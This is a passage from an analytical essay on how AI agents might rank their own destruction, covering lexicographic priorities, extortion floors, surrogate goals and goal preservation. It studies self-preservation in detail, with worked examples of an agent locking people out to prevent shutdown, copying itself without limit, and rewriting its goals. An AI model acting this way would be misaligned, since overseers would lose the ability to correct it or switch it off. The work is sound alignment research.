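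Whether death ranks last also depends on a detail of the formula. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider measuring the variety of actions relative to a default policy. If the default policy gives every available action equal probability, this means subtracting the logarithm of the number of available actions. An agent that chooses among nine moves with equal probability then scores ln 9 − ln 9 = 0, and a dead agent scores ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. They point out that this version no longer favours states with more actions. If only actions count, death also ties with the best possible life. As with AIXI's rewards, a seemingly minor adjustment changes only the value of being alive.

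Another assumption is that everything the agent tracks ends when it dies. In one experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that confined its pet, and the pet's location was part of the state. When *β* was 0, the fence was open about half the time. When *β* equalled *α*, the agent left it open almost all the time, because a roaming pet makes the states more varied. If the pet kept roaming after the agent's death, and its movements still counted in the formula, death would score more than zero. Death could then score higher than a life in which the agent had few choices and the pet was shut in.

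In the experiments, these agents often behaved as if they valued survival. In a grid of four rooms with food in each, an agent went straight to the food when its energy was low and explored all the rooms when it had plenty. An agent that chose its moves at random soon starved. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) reports similar switching between seeking food and exploring in agents that can't observe everything and must act on their beliefs.

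But an agent that ranks death last isn't necessarily cautious. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared two agents balancing a pole on a moving cart, where an agent died if it let the pole tip too far. An agent that earned 1 for each moment alive kept the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from danger. The variety-seeking agent swung it from side to side. Both gave death a value of zero, but only the variety-seeking agent had a reason to go near it. When half of the track responded unreliably to the agent's actions, a preference for varied states drew the agent to that half, which could significantly shorten its life.

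### Logarithmic growth and ruin

Neither of these objectives makes an agent refuse every risk of destruction, because both assign destruction a value of zero, which is only finitely worse than any other outcome. An agent that maximises the growth rate of its wealth does refuse every risk of ruin. John Kelly worked out the best strategy for such an agent in 1956.

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, and stakes the same fraction *f* of their wealth each time. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Wealth grows by multiplication, so its logarithm grows by addition, and the average growth per bet is

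*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

Over a long enough series of bets, a gambler with a higher *g* is almost certain to end up richer than one with a lower *g*. Growth is highest where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2.

| Fraction staked | Average growth in log wealth per bet |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.020 |
| 40% | −0.002 |
| 99% | −1.43 |
| 100% | −∞ |

A gambler who stakes everything risks ending with zero wealth, and the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Ruin therefore counts as minus infinity, and no possible winnings can make up for even a small chance of it. Empowerment also uses a logarithm, but an agent that can't affect anything scores 0 rather than minus infinity, because it still has one possible future and log₂ 1 is 0.

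A gambler doesn't have to value wealth this way, and can coherently maximise expected wealth instead. Such a gambler stakes everything on each bet, because doing so multiplies their wealth by 1.2 on average. After ten bets, their expected wealth is about 6.2 times their starting wealth, but they have a 99.4% chance of having nothing. Kelly's mathematics shows which stake gives the fastest long-run growth, but not that every gambler has to care about long-run growth.

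Giving ruin a utility of minus infinity has the same drawback as maximin. A one-in-a-billion chance of ruin and a 99% chance both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent can't prefer the smaller risk. If every option carries some risk of ruin, the agent has no basis for choosing. This utility assignment also violates the continuity axiom, because the agent won't accept any chance of ruin, however small, to get something better.

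We can avoid this by assuming that a ruined gambler always keeps a little money, but then ruin is only finitely bad. Suppose someone with $100 can bet it all on doubling their money, and keeps one cent if they lose. Winning adds about 0.69 to the logarithm of their wealth and losing subtracts about 9.21, so they accept the bet if the chance of losing is below about 7%.

The logarithm also applies to wealth, not to the agent. Ruin therefore means having no money, and an investor who dies and leaves a fortune hasn't been ruined. For a gambler who cares only about placing bets, having no money is a form of incapacity, because they have nothing to stake. To make an agent treat its own destruction as ruin, a designer would have to define its wealth as falling to zero whenever the agent is destroyed.

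## What happens if a designer stipulates that destruction is worst?

A designer can make an agent rank its destruction last by writing that ranking into its utility function, with no need for a theorem or a special decision rule. How the agent then behaves depends on how far below every other outcome the designer places destruction, and on what the designer counts as destruction.

### A finite penalty

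Suppose an agent can do a safe task worth 10, or a task worth 11 that carries a chance *p* of destruction. If destruction has a utility of −1,000, the riskier task has an expected utility of 11(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 11 − 1,011*p*. This exceeds 10 only if *p* is below 1/1,011, so the agent accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. If destruction has a utility of −1,000,000, the limit is about 1 in 1,000,000.

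An agent whose designer assigns destruction the lowest utility satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But the designer's choice of utility also determines how much risk the agent will take, depending on the value of the other available outcomes. With destruction at −1,000, the agent would accept a 49% chance of destruction for a task worth 1,000.

The penalty also fixes the value of every reduction in risk. When an agent is deciding whether to reduce the risk of the task worth 11, cutting the chance of destruction from 1% to zero is worth about 10, and so is cutting it from 51% to 50%. In *Gambling with Death*, Stefánsson (2017) argues that expected utility theory is too strict here, because it makes the value of a change in risk independent of the original level of risk. A designer can't make the agent care more about the first reduction than the second by choosing a different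 penalty.

A finite penalty makes destruction the worst outcome only if there is a limit to how bad other outcomes can be. The earlier agent, which loses one unit of utility for each person harmed, has no such limit. If destruction has a utility of −1,000, the agent ranks harm to 1,001 people as worse, and a larger penalty only raises the number of people at which this happens.

The designer therefore has to limit how bad every other outcome can be, which might also make threats against the agent less effective. One way is to count harm to more than 999 people as harm to 999, but the agent is then indifferent between harming 999 people and harming a billion. Another is to make each additional person count for less. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives an example in which one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1.5, three have −1.75, and so on towards −2, which leaves −2 free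 for a death. Smith objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently.

Stipulating that destruction is worst also distorts choices under risk. With Smith's numbers for people harmed, a 50% chance of harming a billion people is worth about −1, while harming two people for certain is worth −1.5. So the agent would take a 50% chance of harming a billion people rather than harm two for certain.

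### An infinite penalty

A designer who gives destruction a utility of minus infinity doesn't need a cut-off, because minus infinity is below every finite number. But the agent is then indifferent between large and small risks of destruction, like the gambler who gives ruin the same utility.

Smith describes a doctor choosing between three medications for a disease that is fatal without treatment. All three cure it, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If death has a utility of minus infinity, all three have the same expected utility, and so does giving the patient nothing. An agent choosing how to repair its own failing hardware would be equally unable to rank its options if each carried some risk of destroying it. It also couldn't prefer being destroyed with its factory running to being destroyed with its factory in ruins.

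If one option is completely safe, the agent will not take any risk of destruction, however large the benefit, which violates continuity. Suppose a safe task is worth 10 and another task is worth 11 but has a probability *p* of destroying the agent. The agent prefers the task worth 11 when *p* is zero and the task worth 10 when *p* is even slightly above zero, so no value of *p* makes it indifferent between them.

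Many people think continuity is unreasonable for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of risking your life to gain $10. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for that amount, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small chance of being hit by a car.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, point out that this textbook reply shows only that people take such risks, not that refusing them is unreasonable. They find another argument more challenging. Suppose someone is offered a dollar to take a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, and gets this offer a million times. Someone who always refuses gives up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. They answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing isn't. That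 answer is less helpful to a designer, because an agent with this utility function will refuse every time.

### Survival first, everything else second

A designer can keep the absolute priority and still let the agent compare risks by giving each outcome two utilities instead of one. The agent compares options by the first utility and uses the second only to break ties. This ranking is called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words in the same way, by their first letter and then by their second.

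Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in 1954, and Peter Fishburn covered it in a 1982 book on the foundations of expected utility. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states Hausner's main result. If an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, they can be represented by giving each option a list of utilities and comparing the lists in dictionary order. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, each option needs only one number instead of a list.

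If survival takes absolute priority over paperclips, their utilities are non-Archimedean, because they don't share a common scale. No number of paperclips is then worth as much as a one-in-a-billion chance of survival.

Shakerinava and colleagues study an agent with one infinitely bad outcome. Under an axiom they call Safety First, any lottery with a chance of this outcome is worse than every lottery without one. They prove that we can then assign the bad outcome the utility pair (−1, 0) and each safe outcome the pair (0, *u*), where *u* is its ordinary utility. When we average these pairs over a lottery, the first number is minus the probability of the bad outcome.

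If the bad outcome is destruction, the safe task has utilities of (0, 10). The task worth 11 with a one-in-a-billion risk has utilities of about (−0.000000001, 11), so the agent chooses the safe task. If both tasks carried the same risk, it would choose the one worth 11. Smith's doctor can now choose the third medication, because its first number is −0.00000001, which is higher than −0.2 and −0.01 for the other two.

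Shakerinava and colleagues compare this lexicographic design with two others, using an agent that must reach a target by crossing or avoiding dangerous ground. With a finite penalty, the agent trades path length against risk. With a cap on risk, it takes the shortest path that stays under the cap. The lexicographic agent takes the path with the lowest risk, however long it is. They also show that, under some standard assumptions, a lexicographic agent has a fixed policy that is best wherever it starts. An agent with a cap may have no such policy, and may need to choose some actions at random.

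The drawback is that the agent's other goals almost never affect its choices. They matter only when two options carry exactly the same chance of destruction, and almost anything an agent does will change that chance slightly. A lexicographic paperclip agent would fireproof its servers before making any paperclips. It would then protect them from floods, earthquakes and asteroids, and continue for as long as it could make its destruction less likely.

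In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) gives a similar example about charity. Suppose one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if we pay for their training, so all charitable donations should then go to art. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson says that paying any finite price for a tiny change in probability seems fanatical, but concedes that an infinitely strong preference may justify it.

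### Can the agent ignore small risks?

Huemer considers two ways to relax the priority. If it applies only when the bad outcome is certain, it will almost never apply. If it applies only above some threshold, such as a 1-in-1,000 risk, the agent is allowed to do either of two tasks that each carry a risk of 0.8 in 1,000, but not both, because together they carry a risk of about 1.6 in 1,000.

Others think a threshold can work. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance about risk, and Smith develops its approach. In one version, the agent ignores outcomes with probabilities below the threshold, adjusts the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then compares its options in dictionary order.

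Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, object that a rule of ignoring very small probabilities will either ignore risks that nobody should ignore, even the certain death of a person, or be unusable by agents with limited information and computing power. Suppose an agent is sure to be destroyed in one of 10,000 equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so an agent that examines them separately and ignores anything below 1 in 1,000 will ignore them all.

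*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes rounding instead. Its agents have absolute duties, such as a duty not to kill. For each option, the agent calculates how seriously it should expect to violate its duties and rounds the result. It chooses the option with the lowest rounded figure and breaks ties by ordinary expected value.

A designer can have the agent round its probability of destruction to the nearest 1 in 1,000. A risk of 0.4 in 1,000 rounds to zero, so the agent can accept it to do a better task. A risk of 0.6 in 1,000 rounds to 1 in 1,000, so the agent refuses it if a safe option is available, whatever the benefit. If its only options carry risks of 0.6 and 1.4 in 1,000, both round to the same number, and it can choose the more valuable one.

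The table compares the four designs. In each column, the agent chooses between a less risky task and a more valuable one.

| Treatment of destruction | 10 with no risk, or 11 with a one-in-a-billion risk | 10 with a one-in-a-million risk, or 11 with a two-in-a-million risk | 10 with no risk, or 1,000 with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of −1,000 | 11 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Utility of minus infinity | 10 | Indifferent | 10 |
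| Survival first | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Survival first, with rounding | 11 | 11 | 10 |

Rounding gives the most sensible answers here, but small risks can still accumulate. An agent that takes a 0.4-in-1,000 risk a thousand times has about a 33% chance of being destroyed. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some risks.

Rounding also violates independence, as Barrington shows with an example. Ronnie is pointing a 100-chamber revolver with one loaded chamber at Amber. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, but no duty to save lives. If he knew the first chamber was loaded, he shouldn't pull the trigger, because he would kill Amber. If he knew it was empty, he shouldn't pull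 it either, because he would frighten her for nothing. But if a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he should pull it when he doesn't know whether the first chamber is loaded.

Barrington argues that this isn't irrational for an agent that cares about its duties as well as the value of outcomes. Money-pump arguments show that an agent can end up with a less valuable outcome than it could have had, but such an agent already accepts that doing its duty may lead to a less valuable outcome.

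Barrington's main reason for giving AI systems absolute constraints is that their designers may have given them the wrong goals. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a good reason for killing them. This is a strong argument for a constraint against mass killing but a weak one for a constraint against the system's own destruction. A system that concludes it should be shut down could easily be right, perhaps because it has discovered a dangerous fault in itself, and people would usually lose much less if it were wrong.

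### What counts as destruction?

A designer also has to define destruction in terms the agent can apply. The more heavily the agent weighs destruction, the more its behaviour depends on the details of this definition.

| Case | If it counts as destruction | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A pause | The agent resists repairs that require a restart | It accepts a pause if it trusts people to restart it |
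| Deletion of the original after copying | It refuses to move to a new server | It moves, and may make spare copies |
| Replacement by a successor | It resists even a better successor with the same goals | It may hand over its work willingly |
| A change of goals | It resists retraining | It may give up its goals in order to survive |

None of these definitions is safe in every respect. Suppose the agent survives as long as one copy does, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of being lost in a given year. The chance of losing every copy is 1% with two copies and one in a billion with nine. A tenth copy reduces the risk further, so an agent that puts survival first will make it, and then an eleventh. If destruction instead carried a finite penalty of −1,000, the agent would stop once the resources needed for another copy were worth more to it than the small reduction in risk.

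If a change of goals doesn't count as destruction, an agent that puts survival first has a reason to rewrite its own goals whenever that would make it more likely to survive. The paperclip agent might turn itself into a popular entertainment program that nobody would want to delete. This would fit the designer's ranking, but the agent would no longer make paperclips.

A definition can also have loopholes. Barrington warns that a system forbidden to kill people might instead make them so miserable that they kill themselves. If destruction means that no copy of the program exists, an agent might store itself in a vault and never run again. If destruction means using less than a certain amount of computing power, the agent might keep a pointless calculation running just above the limit. Counting incapacity as destruction would rule out both, but the designer would then have to specify how little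 influence counts as incapacity.

Any such line can seem arbitrary, because an agent can deteriorate gradually. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss a series of incomes that starts above $1 million a year and falls one dollar at a time to zero. An agent could similarly lose one memory chip after another until nothing is left. It seems reasonable for the agent to risk losing one more chip for a good enough chance of getting one back.

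But small risks like these can add up to a risk of destruction. Suppose there are only five stages, from fully intact (A) to destroyed (E). The agent is indifferent between staying at B and an even chance of A or C, between C and an even chance of B or D, and between D and an even chance of C or E. Replacing C in the first gamble with the second gamble, and then D with the third, gives a gamble with a one-in-eight chance of E. The agent must be indifferent between this gamble and staying at B, even though the best possible outcome is A, which is only slightly better than B.

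Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that this works for any number of stages, as long as indifference is transitive and the agent doesn't mind swapping one prize for another it likes equally. An agent that refuses every such gamble must therefore treat the loss of some particular chip as a radical break. The two suggest the mistake may be assuming that a small loss is always worth risking for a small gain. They compare this to a sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. A designer who wants an absolute priority has to decide which chip's loss counts as the break.

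### Such an agent resists being switched off

If permanent shutdown counts as destruction, an agent that ranks destruction last has a strong reason to prevent it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people will switch the paperclip agent off permanently, and it can remove this risk by locking them out, which would lower its utility by 5. With its original utilities of 10 for surviving with the factory running and 8 for being destroyed with the factory running, leaving people alone has an expected utility of 9.98 and locking them out has 5, so it leaves them alone. If the designer lowers the utility of destruction to −1,000, the expected utility of leaving them alone falls to −0.1, so the agent locks them out. An agent that puts survival first would lock them out whatever else it had to give up, as long as doing so didn't create a greater risk of destruction.

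The designer could say that being switched off by authorised people doesn't count as destruction. The agent would then have no reason to avoid the off switch itself. But if a stored system is less likely to be destroyed than a running one, an agent that puts survival first will try to get itself switched off, much like the shutdown-seeking systems that Goldstein and Robinson propose.

Barrington suggests keeping the agent's preference for staying on and adding absolute duties not to interfere with the shutdown button and to comply if someone presses it. The designer then doesn't have to make the agent exactly indifferent to the button, but still has to specify the duties without loopholes and train the agent to follow them.

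A designer could add the same duties to an agent that ranks destruction last, but would have to decide whether the duties or avoiding destruction takes priority. If avoiding destruction comes first, the agent will disable the button whenever that makes it safer. If the duties come first, the agent will let people destroy it when it could have survived by disabling the button. Barrington would say that such an agent may still value its destruction least without acting on that value. But if an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, it also includes whether the agent kept its duties. The agent then ranks surviving by disabling the button below its own destruction.

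## Would such a ranking protect the agent from worse threats, and would the agent keep it?

An agent that ranks its destruction last is harder to switch off, but the ranking might also protect it from extortion, because an extortionist would have nothing worse to threaten. How much this helps depends on how the designer creates the ranking and whether the agent would keep it, since an agent that can edit its own program may be able to edit its utility function.

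### Why the lowest point matters to an extortionist

Suppose an agent values its current situation at 10. An extortionist demands some of its resources, and giving them up would reduce that value to 5. Destruction is worth 0. An outcome worse than destruction, such as capture by people who would turn the agent against its goal, is worth −100.

An extortionist who knows these numbers should threaten capture. If the agent thinks the extortionist will carry out the threat with probability *q*, refusing is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*. This is less than 5, the value of giving in, when *q* is above 5/110, so the agent gives in when *q* is above about 4.5%. If the extortionist could threaten only destruction, refusing would be worth 10 − 10*q*, and the agent would give in only when *q* was above 50%.

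A designer can ensure that nothing ranks below destruction by raising the value of capture to 0, which creates a floor, or by lowering the value of destruction to −101. These changes have opposite effects on the extortionist's position.

| Utilities | Most effective threat | Agent gives in above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Capture | 4.5% |
| Capture raised to 0 | Capture or destruction | 50% |
| Destruction lowered to −101 | Destruction | 4.5% |

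Ranking destruction lower only gives the extortionist a different threat, probably one that is easier to carry out. The protection therefore comes from the floor rather than the ranking itself.

A drawback of the floor is that the agent no longer prefers destruction to capture. Suppose the agent must choose between certain destruction and a gamble with a 99% chance of capture and a 1% chance of keeping its current situation. Without the floor, the gamble is worth −98.9, so the agent chooses destruction. With the floor, the gamble is worth 0.1 and destruction is worth 0, so the agent takes the gamble.

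Whether extortion works depends on more than how bad the threatened outcome is for the victim. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can spend $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob cares only about his money, he should pay once he thinks she is more than 10% likely to press it. But if Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to retaliate, carrying out the threat would cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500. Bob may also refuse because paying would encourage other people to threaten him.

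Retaliation is harder for an agent facing destruction, because it has to arrange the retaliation in advance. That makes destruction an attractive threat even when the victim considers other outcomes equally bad.

A floor also doesn't protect an agent that has a lot to lose. If the agent's current situation improves from 10 to 1,000 and the extortionist still demands 5, the agent gives in whenever the chance of being destroyed for refusing is above 0.5%. A commenter on Armstrong's *Change utility, reduce extortion* objects that an extortionist could wait until an agent is very well off before threatening to take everything away. An upper limit on utility would help, but Armstrong rejects it because the agent would then have little reason to achieve anything above the limit. Another commenter suggests that the agent could stop growing until it was safe from the extortionist, without changing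 its values.

### Armstrong's floor is far below destruction

Armstrong's proposal concerns a friendly AI with an unbounded utility function *U*, which another AI could threaten with unlimited harm. The designers first choose a level *z* so low that *U* would almost certainly never fall below it unless some AI deliberately pushed it there. They then replace *U* with

*U′* = max(*U*, *z*),

which leaves every outcome above *z* unchanged and gives every outcome below it the value *z*. If *z* is −50 in our example, capture rises from −100 to −50, and the agent gives in above 8.3% instead of 4.5%.

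This makes the agent indifferent between all the outcomes below *z*. Armstrong therefore describes a second curve, which has its lowest point at *z* − 1 and still ranks the outcomes originally worth less than *z* − 1 in their original order. With *z* at −50, an outcome originally worth −51 would keep that value, while one worth −100 might get −50.8 and one worth −1,000 might get −50.9. The agent still prefers the −100 outcome to the −1,000 one, but the most effective threat is now the outcome worth −51.

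Under the second curve, the agent would prefer the outcome originally worth −1,000 to the one originally worth −51. Armstrong accepts this strange preference because the agent would almost never end up in that range by accident.

But terrible outcomes don't always involve an extortionist. A blackmailer might tell an AI that an asteroid may be heading for Earth, and demand a pony for revealing whether the asteroid is real. If the designers have taught the AI to disregard asteroid impacts because most people who mention them are bluffing, it may ignore a real one. Armstrong answers that *z* should be below even human extinction, so the AI would still try to prevent an impact.

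This answer doesn't work for a floor at the agent's own destruction. A fire or a hardware fault can destroy an agent without anyone intending it, and accidents can also produce outcomes that the agent ranks even lower. The agent would therefore have to choose among outcomes that the floor treats as equal, and often enough for its indifference to matter.

A floor like this can make an agent indifferent between outcomes it used to rank differently. The paperclip agent values survival with the factory running at 10, destruction with the factory running at 8, survival without the factory at 1, and destruction without the factory at 0. A floor at 0 changes nothing, so the agent still ranks survival without the factory below destruction with the factory running. To make destruction tied for worst, the floor has to be at 8, the value of the best outcome in which the agent is destroyed. Every outcome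 except survival with the factory running is then worth 8.

When the fire breaks out, protecting the factory floor and protecting the server room are now both worth 9, so the agent has no preference between them. Once its own destruction is certain, it also doesn't care whether the factory burns down.

### Giving extortionists a harmless target

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) proposes protecting an agent by making it rank something else below its own destruction. In his example, Alice wants to make money but cares even more about survival, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. Alice changes her utility function so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the change works, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.

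Baumann calls this a surrogate goal. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of work on the subject, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016.

If the sphere is worth −101 to our agent, an extortionist gets slightly more leverage from the sphere than from capture. The agent still gives in above about 4.5%, so it may lose as many resources as before. But if it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a platinum sphere, which matters to nobody else and didn't matter to the agent before the change.

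Baumann sets several conditions for this to work:

- The surrogate goal must not interfere with the agent's other goals. Platinum spheres of exactly this size almost never occur, so Alice can usually ignore them. She could also care about them only when someone makes one to carry out a threat, but then she needs a reliable way to distinguish threats from ordinary trade.
- Bob must not be able to violate both goals at once. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, killing her would violate it too. Bob might also threaten to make the sphere and kill her, so Baumann suggests that larger spheres should be worse for her. Bob can then raise the stakes without adding a threat to her life.
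- Bob must believe that Alice has changed. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life as before.
- Threatening Alice should be about as attractive as it was before. If it becomes easier, she will lose more resources. If it becomes harder, extortionists may punish her to discourage others from doing the same.

The last condition is hard to maintain because the price of platinum may change, and some extortionists may be able to get platinum more easily than others. Baumann's later essay, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the first and third conditions can conflict. People often learn what an agent cares about by watching what it does, so an agent that spends a lot on staying alive and nothing on preventing spheres will seem to care about survival and not about spheres.

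The essay also points out that a harmful act can have effects that a harmless substitute doesn't reproduce. A punch may knock someone out so they can't fight back, but a tap on the chest won't, however much they claim to dislike it. This problem is especially serious for threats of destruction, because destroying an agent removes an opponent as well as punishing it. An extortionist may therefore prefer to destroy the agent even if the agent thinks the sphere is worse.

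A surrogate goal also gives an agent a reason to take more risks when it bargains, because a failed negotiation does less damage to what it originally cared about. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as one of the main open problems. If other agents expect the change to make their opponent more demanding, they may refuse to cooperate with it. The agenda suggests that an agent may need to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so that it already dislikes the threatened outcome when it sets its demands.

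*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could respond to harmless threats as they would to harmful ones. Its 101 scenarios contained pairs of threats that would cost the threatener the same amount. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business or to burn $100. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money.

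Telling the models to adopt this goal worked poorly. Training a model to answer the harmless threats as it had answered the harmful ones worked best, and a three-step method worked almost as well. In that method, a model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the corresponding harmful threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a separate conversation, where it can't see that the original threat was harmless. Knowing that might make it less willing to give in.

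The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. These tests used models as old as GPT-3.5, and they measured only how the target responds, not whether an extortionist would choose the harmless threat.

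### What happens if the utility function is reversed?

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) considers another danger of describing terrible outcomes to an AI. If an AI contains a complete description of human values, a single error that reverses the sign of its utility function would make it pursue whatever people consider worst. Yudkowsky calls an AI a hyperexistential risk if it would bring about something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He recommends designs that no simple error could turn into such an AI.

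Reversing our original agent's utilities makes capture worth 100 and destruction 0, so the agent would seek capture. With the floor, capture and destruction are both worth 0, and the reversed agent could choose either. If the designer had lowered destruction to −101 instead, the reversed agent would value destruction most, at 101, and try to destroy itself. That might be a useful safeguard, but the agent would value capture almost as much, at 100, and might settle for it if it couldn't easily destroy itself.

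Yudkowsky considers giving an AI a harmless worst outcome, much like Baumann's sphere. The AI would treat a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number on it as the worst thing that could exist. If an error reversed its utility function, it would fill the universe with these papers, which would be no worse for people than filling it with paperclips.

Baumann reports that Armstrong has suggested a utility function that would lead to a good result even when reversed. It gives 1 to one excellent outcome, −1 to a different excellent outcome and 0 to everything else. The AI will produce something excellent whether it maximises or minimises this function, under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes it can bring about. But the function ranks one of the excellent outcomes below every disaster, including the AI's destruction, so an agent maximising it would rather be destroyed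 than bring that outcome about.

Yudkowsky rejects ranking the piece of paper as the worst outcome because he expects the AI to drop that ranking. Nobody would have a reason to make such a paper unless the AI's utility function ranked it worst. The AI's current values therefore give it a reason to build a successor that doesn't mind the paper, since doing so makes the paper less likely to exist.

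To fix this, he chooses an event that people don't otherwise care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting the event from the utility function wouldn't prevent it, so the AI has a reason to keep caring about it. The event must also be easy to prevent, and the AI must not mind it so much that the AI neglects everything else.

Yudkowsky prefers an AI that never represents fates worse than death. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid large effects on the world that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from examples, people could give death and anything worse the same "bad" label. Reversing its utility function then wouldn't direct it towards the worst fates, because it wouldn't have the information to identify them.

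This has the same drawback as a floor. A comment on another copy of the article, Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, points out that an AI forced to choose between human extinction and something worse would be indifferent between them. The AI also wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another comment expresses doubt that an AI can learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, since valuing the absence of pain means comparing it with pain.

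### When agents preserve their goals

Yudkowsky's argument about deletion seems to conflict with the usual view that agents protect their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a version of that view for agents that can rewrite themselves at every step. They compare three ways an agent could evaluate a change to itself:

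- A hedonistic agent evaluates the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It therefore gains by adopting a function that gives every situation the highest score.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but doesn't realise that the change will affect its later actions. It is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how the change will affect its later actions.

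Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic version exploits the bug, but the realistic version doesn't, because its future self would stop trying to win at chess, which is worse by its current utility function.

They prove in Theorem 16 that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will only change into versions that still choose the best actions by its original utility function. It may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster. If such an agent ranks its destruction last, it would therefore keep acting on that ranking.

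A hedonistic agent, by contrast, could acquire such a ranking by accident. After it has rewritten its goals, every step of life is worth 1. If it assigns no value to anything after destruction, as AIXI does, every endless life gets the highest possible total and every life that ends gets less, so destruction is strictly worst. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, or might instead not mind being shut down. They don't work out which conditions lead to which result.

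Theorem 16 doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, because it assumes that changing the agent's utility function affects what the agent observes only through its actions. Under that assumption, deleting the piece of paper from the agent's values wouldn't make anyone less likely to produce one. It would only stop the agent's successor from trying to prevent it.

Extortion violates this assumption, since an extortionist chooses a threat based on what the agent dislikes. The theorem also doesn't cover an accidental sign reversal, because Everitt and colleagues consider only changes the agent makes to itself.

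Even when deletion would help, it may not help much. If there is a 1% chance that an extortionist will carry out a threat to make the platinum sphere, our agent expects to lose 1% of the difference between 10 and −101, or 1.11. If it deletes the sphere from its values, the extortionist will probably threaten capture again, for an expected loss of 1.10. Deletion then reduces the agent's expected loss by only 0.01.

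The agent would do better to replace the sphere with a new surrogate, such as a platinum cube. It doesn't mind cubes, so by its current values the expected loss would fall to zero. Baumann acknowledges that an agent might want to do this. But if extortionists expect it to keep changing its surrogate goals, they may stop believing in any of them and threaten capture instead.

Baumann suggests that the agent could place final value on keeping its modified utility function. One commenter on his essay objects that the agent might still escape the problem in other ways, by changing how it makes decisions so that it resists extortion, or by destroying itself if it thinks the threat of spheres outweighs its reasons to survive. An agent that ranks destruction below the sphere wouldn't destroy itself to escape, but then the sphere would no longer be the most effective threat.

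An agent could instead choose the best overall policy at the start and follow it without reconsidering at every step. Baumann argues that if the best policy is to respond to threats of spheres as though they mattered, this agent will do so without changing its utility function.

Forbidding every change to an agent's values can also be risky. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who let their AI change its values only with human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal that might reduce further harm. The developers could allow surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, but the AI would then have to judge whether that exception applied.

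### Changing goals to influence others

An agent can have a good reason to change its utility function if other agents can see the change and will treat it better as a result. In 2008, Omohundro described an agent that makes itself want revenge, even at great loss to itself, so that others won't attack it. The agent judges the change by its current goals, as a realistic agent should, but it can now serve those goals better by adopting different ones.

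For the same reason, our agent might install a floor at destruction without being told to. Suppose an extortionist threatens capture and is 20% likely to carry out the threat if the agent refuses. The original agent gives in and gets 5. An agent with the floor would refuse, because it gives in only when that probability is above 50%. If the extortionist can see the floor, it has little reason to make the threat, and the agent keeps its 10.

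The extortionist might make the threat despite the floor. The agent would then refuse, which is worth 10 − 110 × 0.2 = −12 by its original utilities. Installing the floor is still better than giving in if the chance that the extortionist does so is below 5/22, or about 23%.

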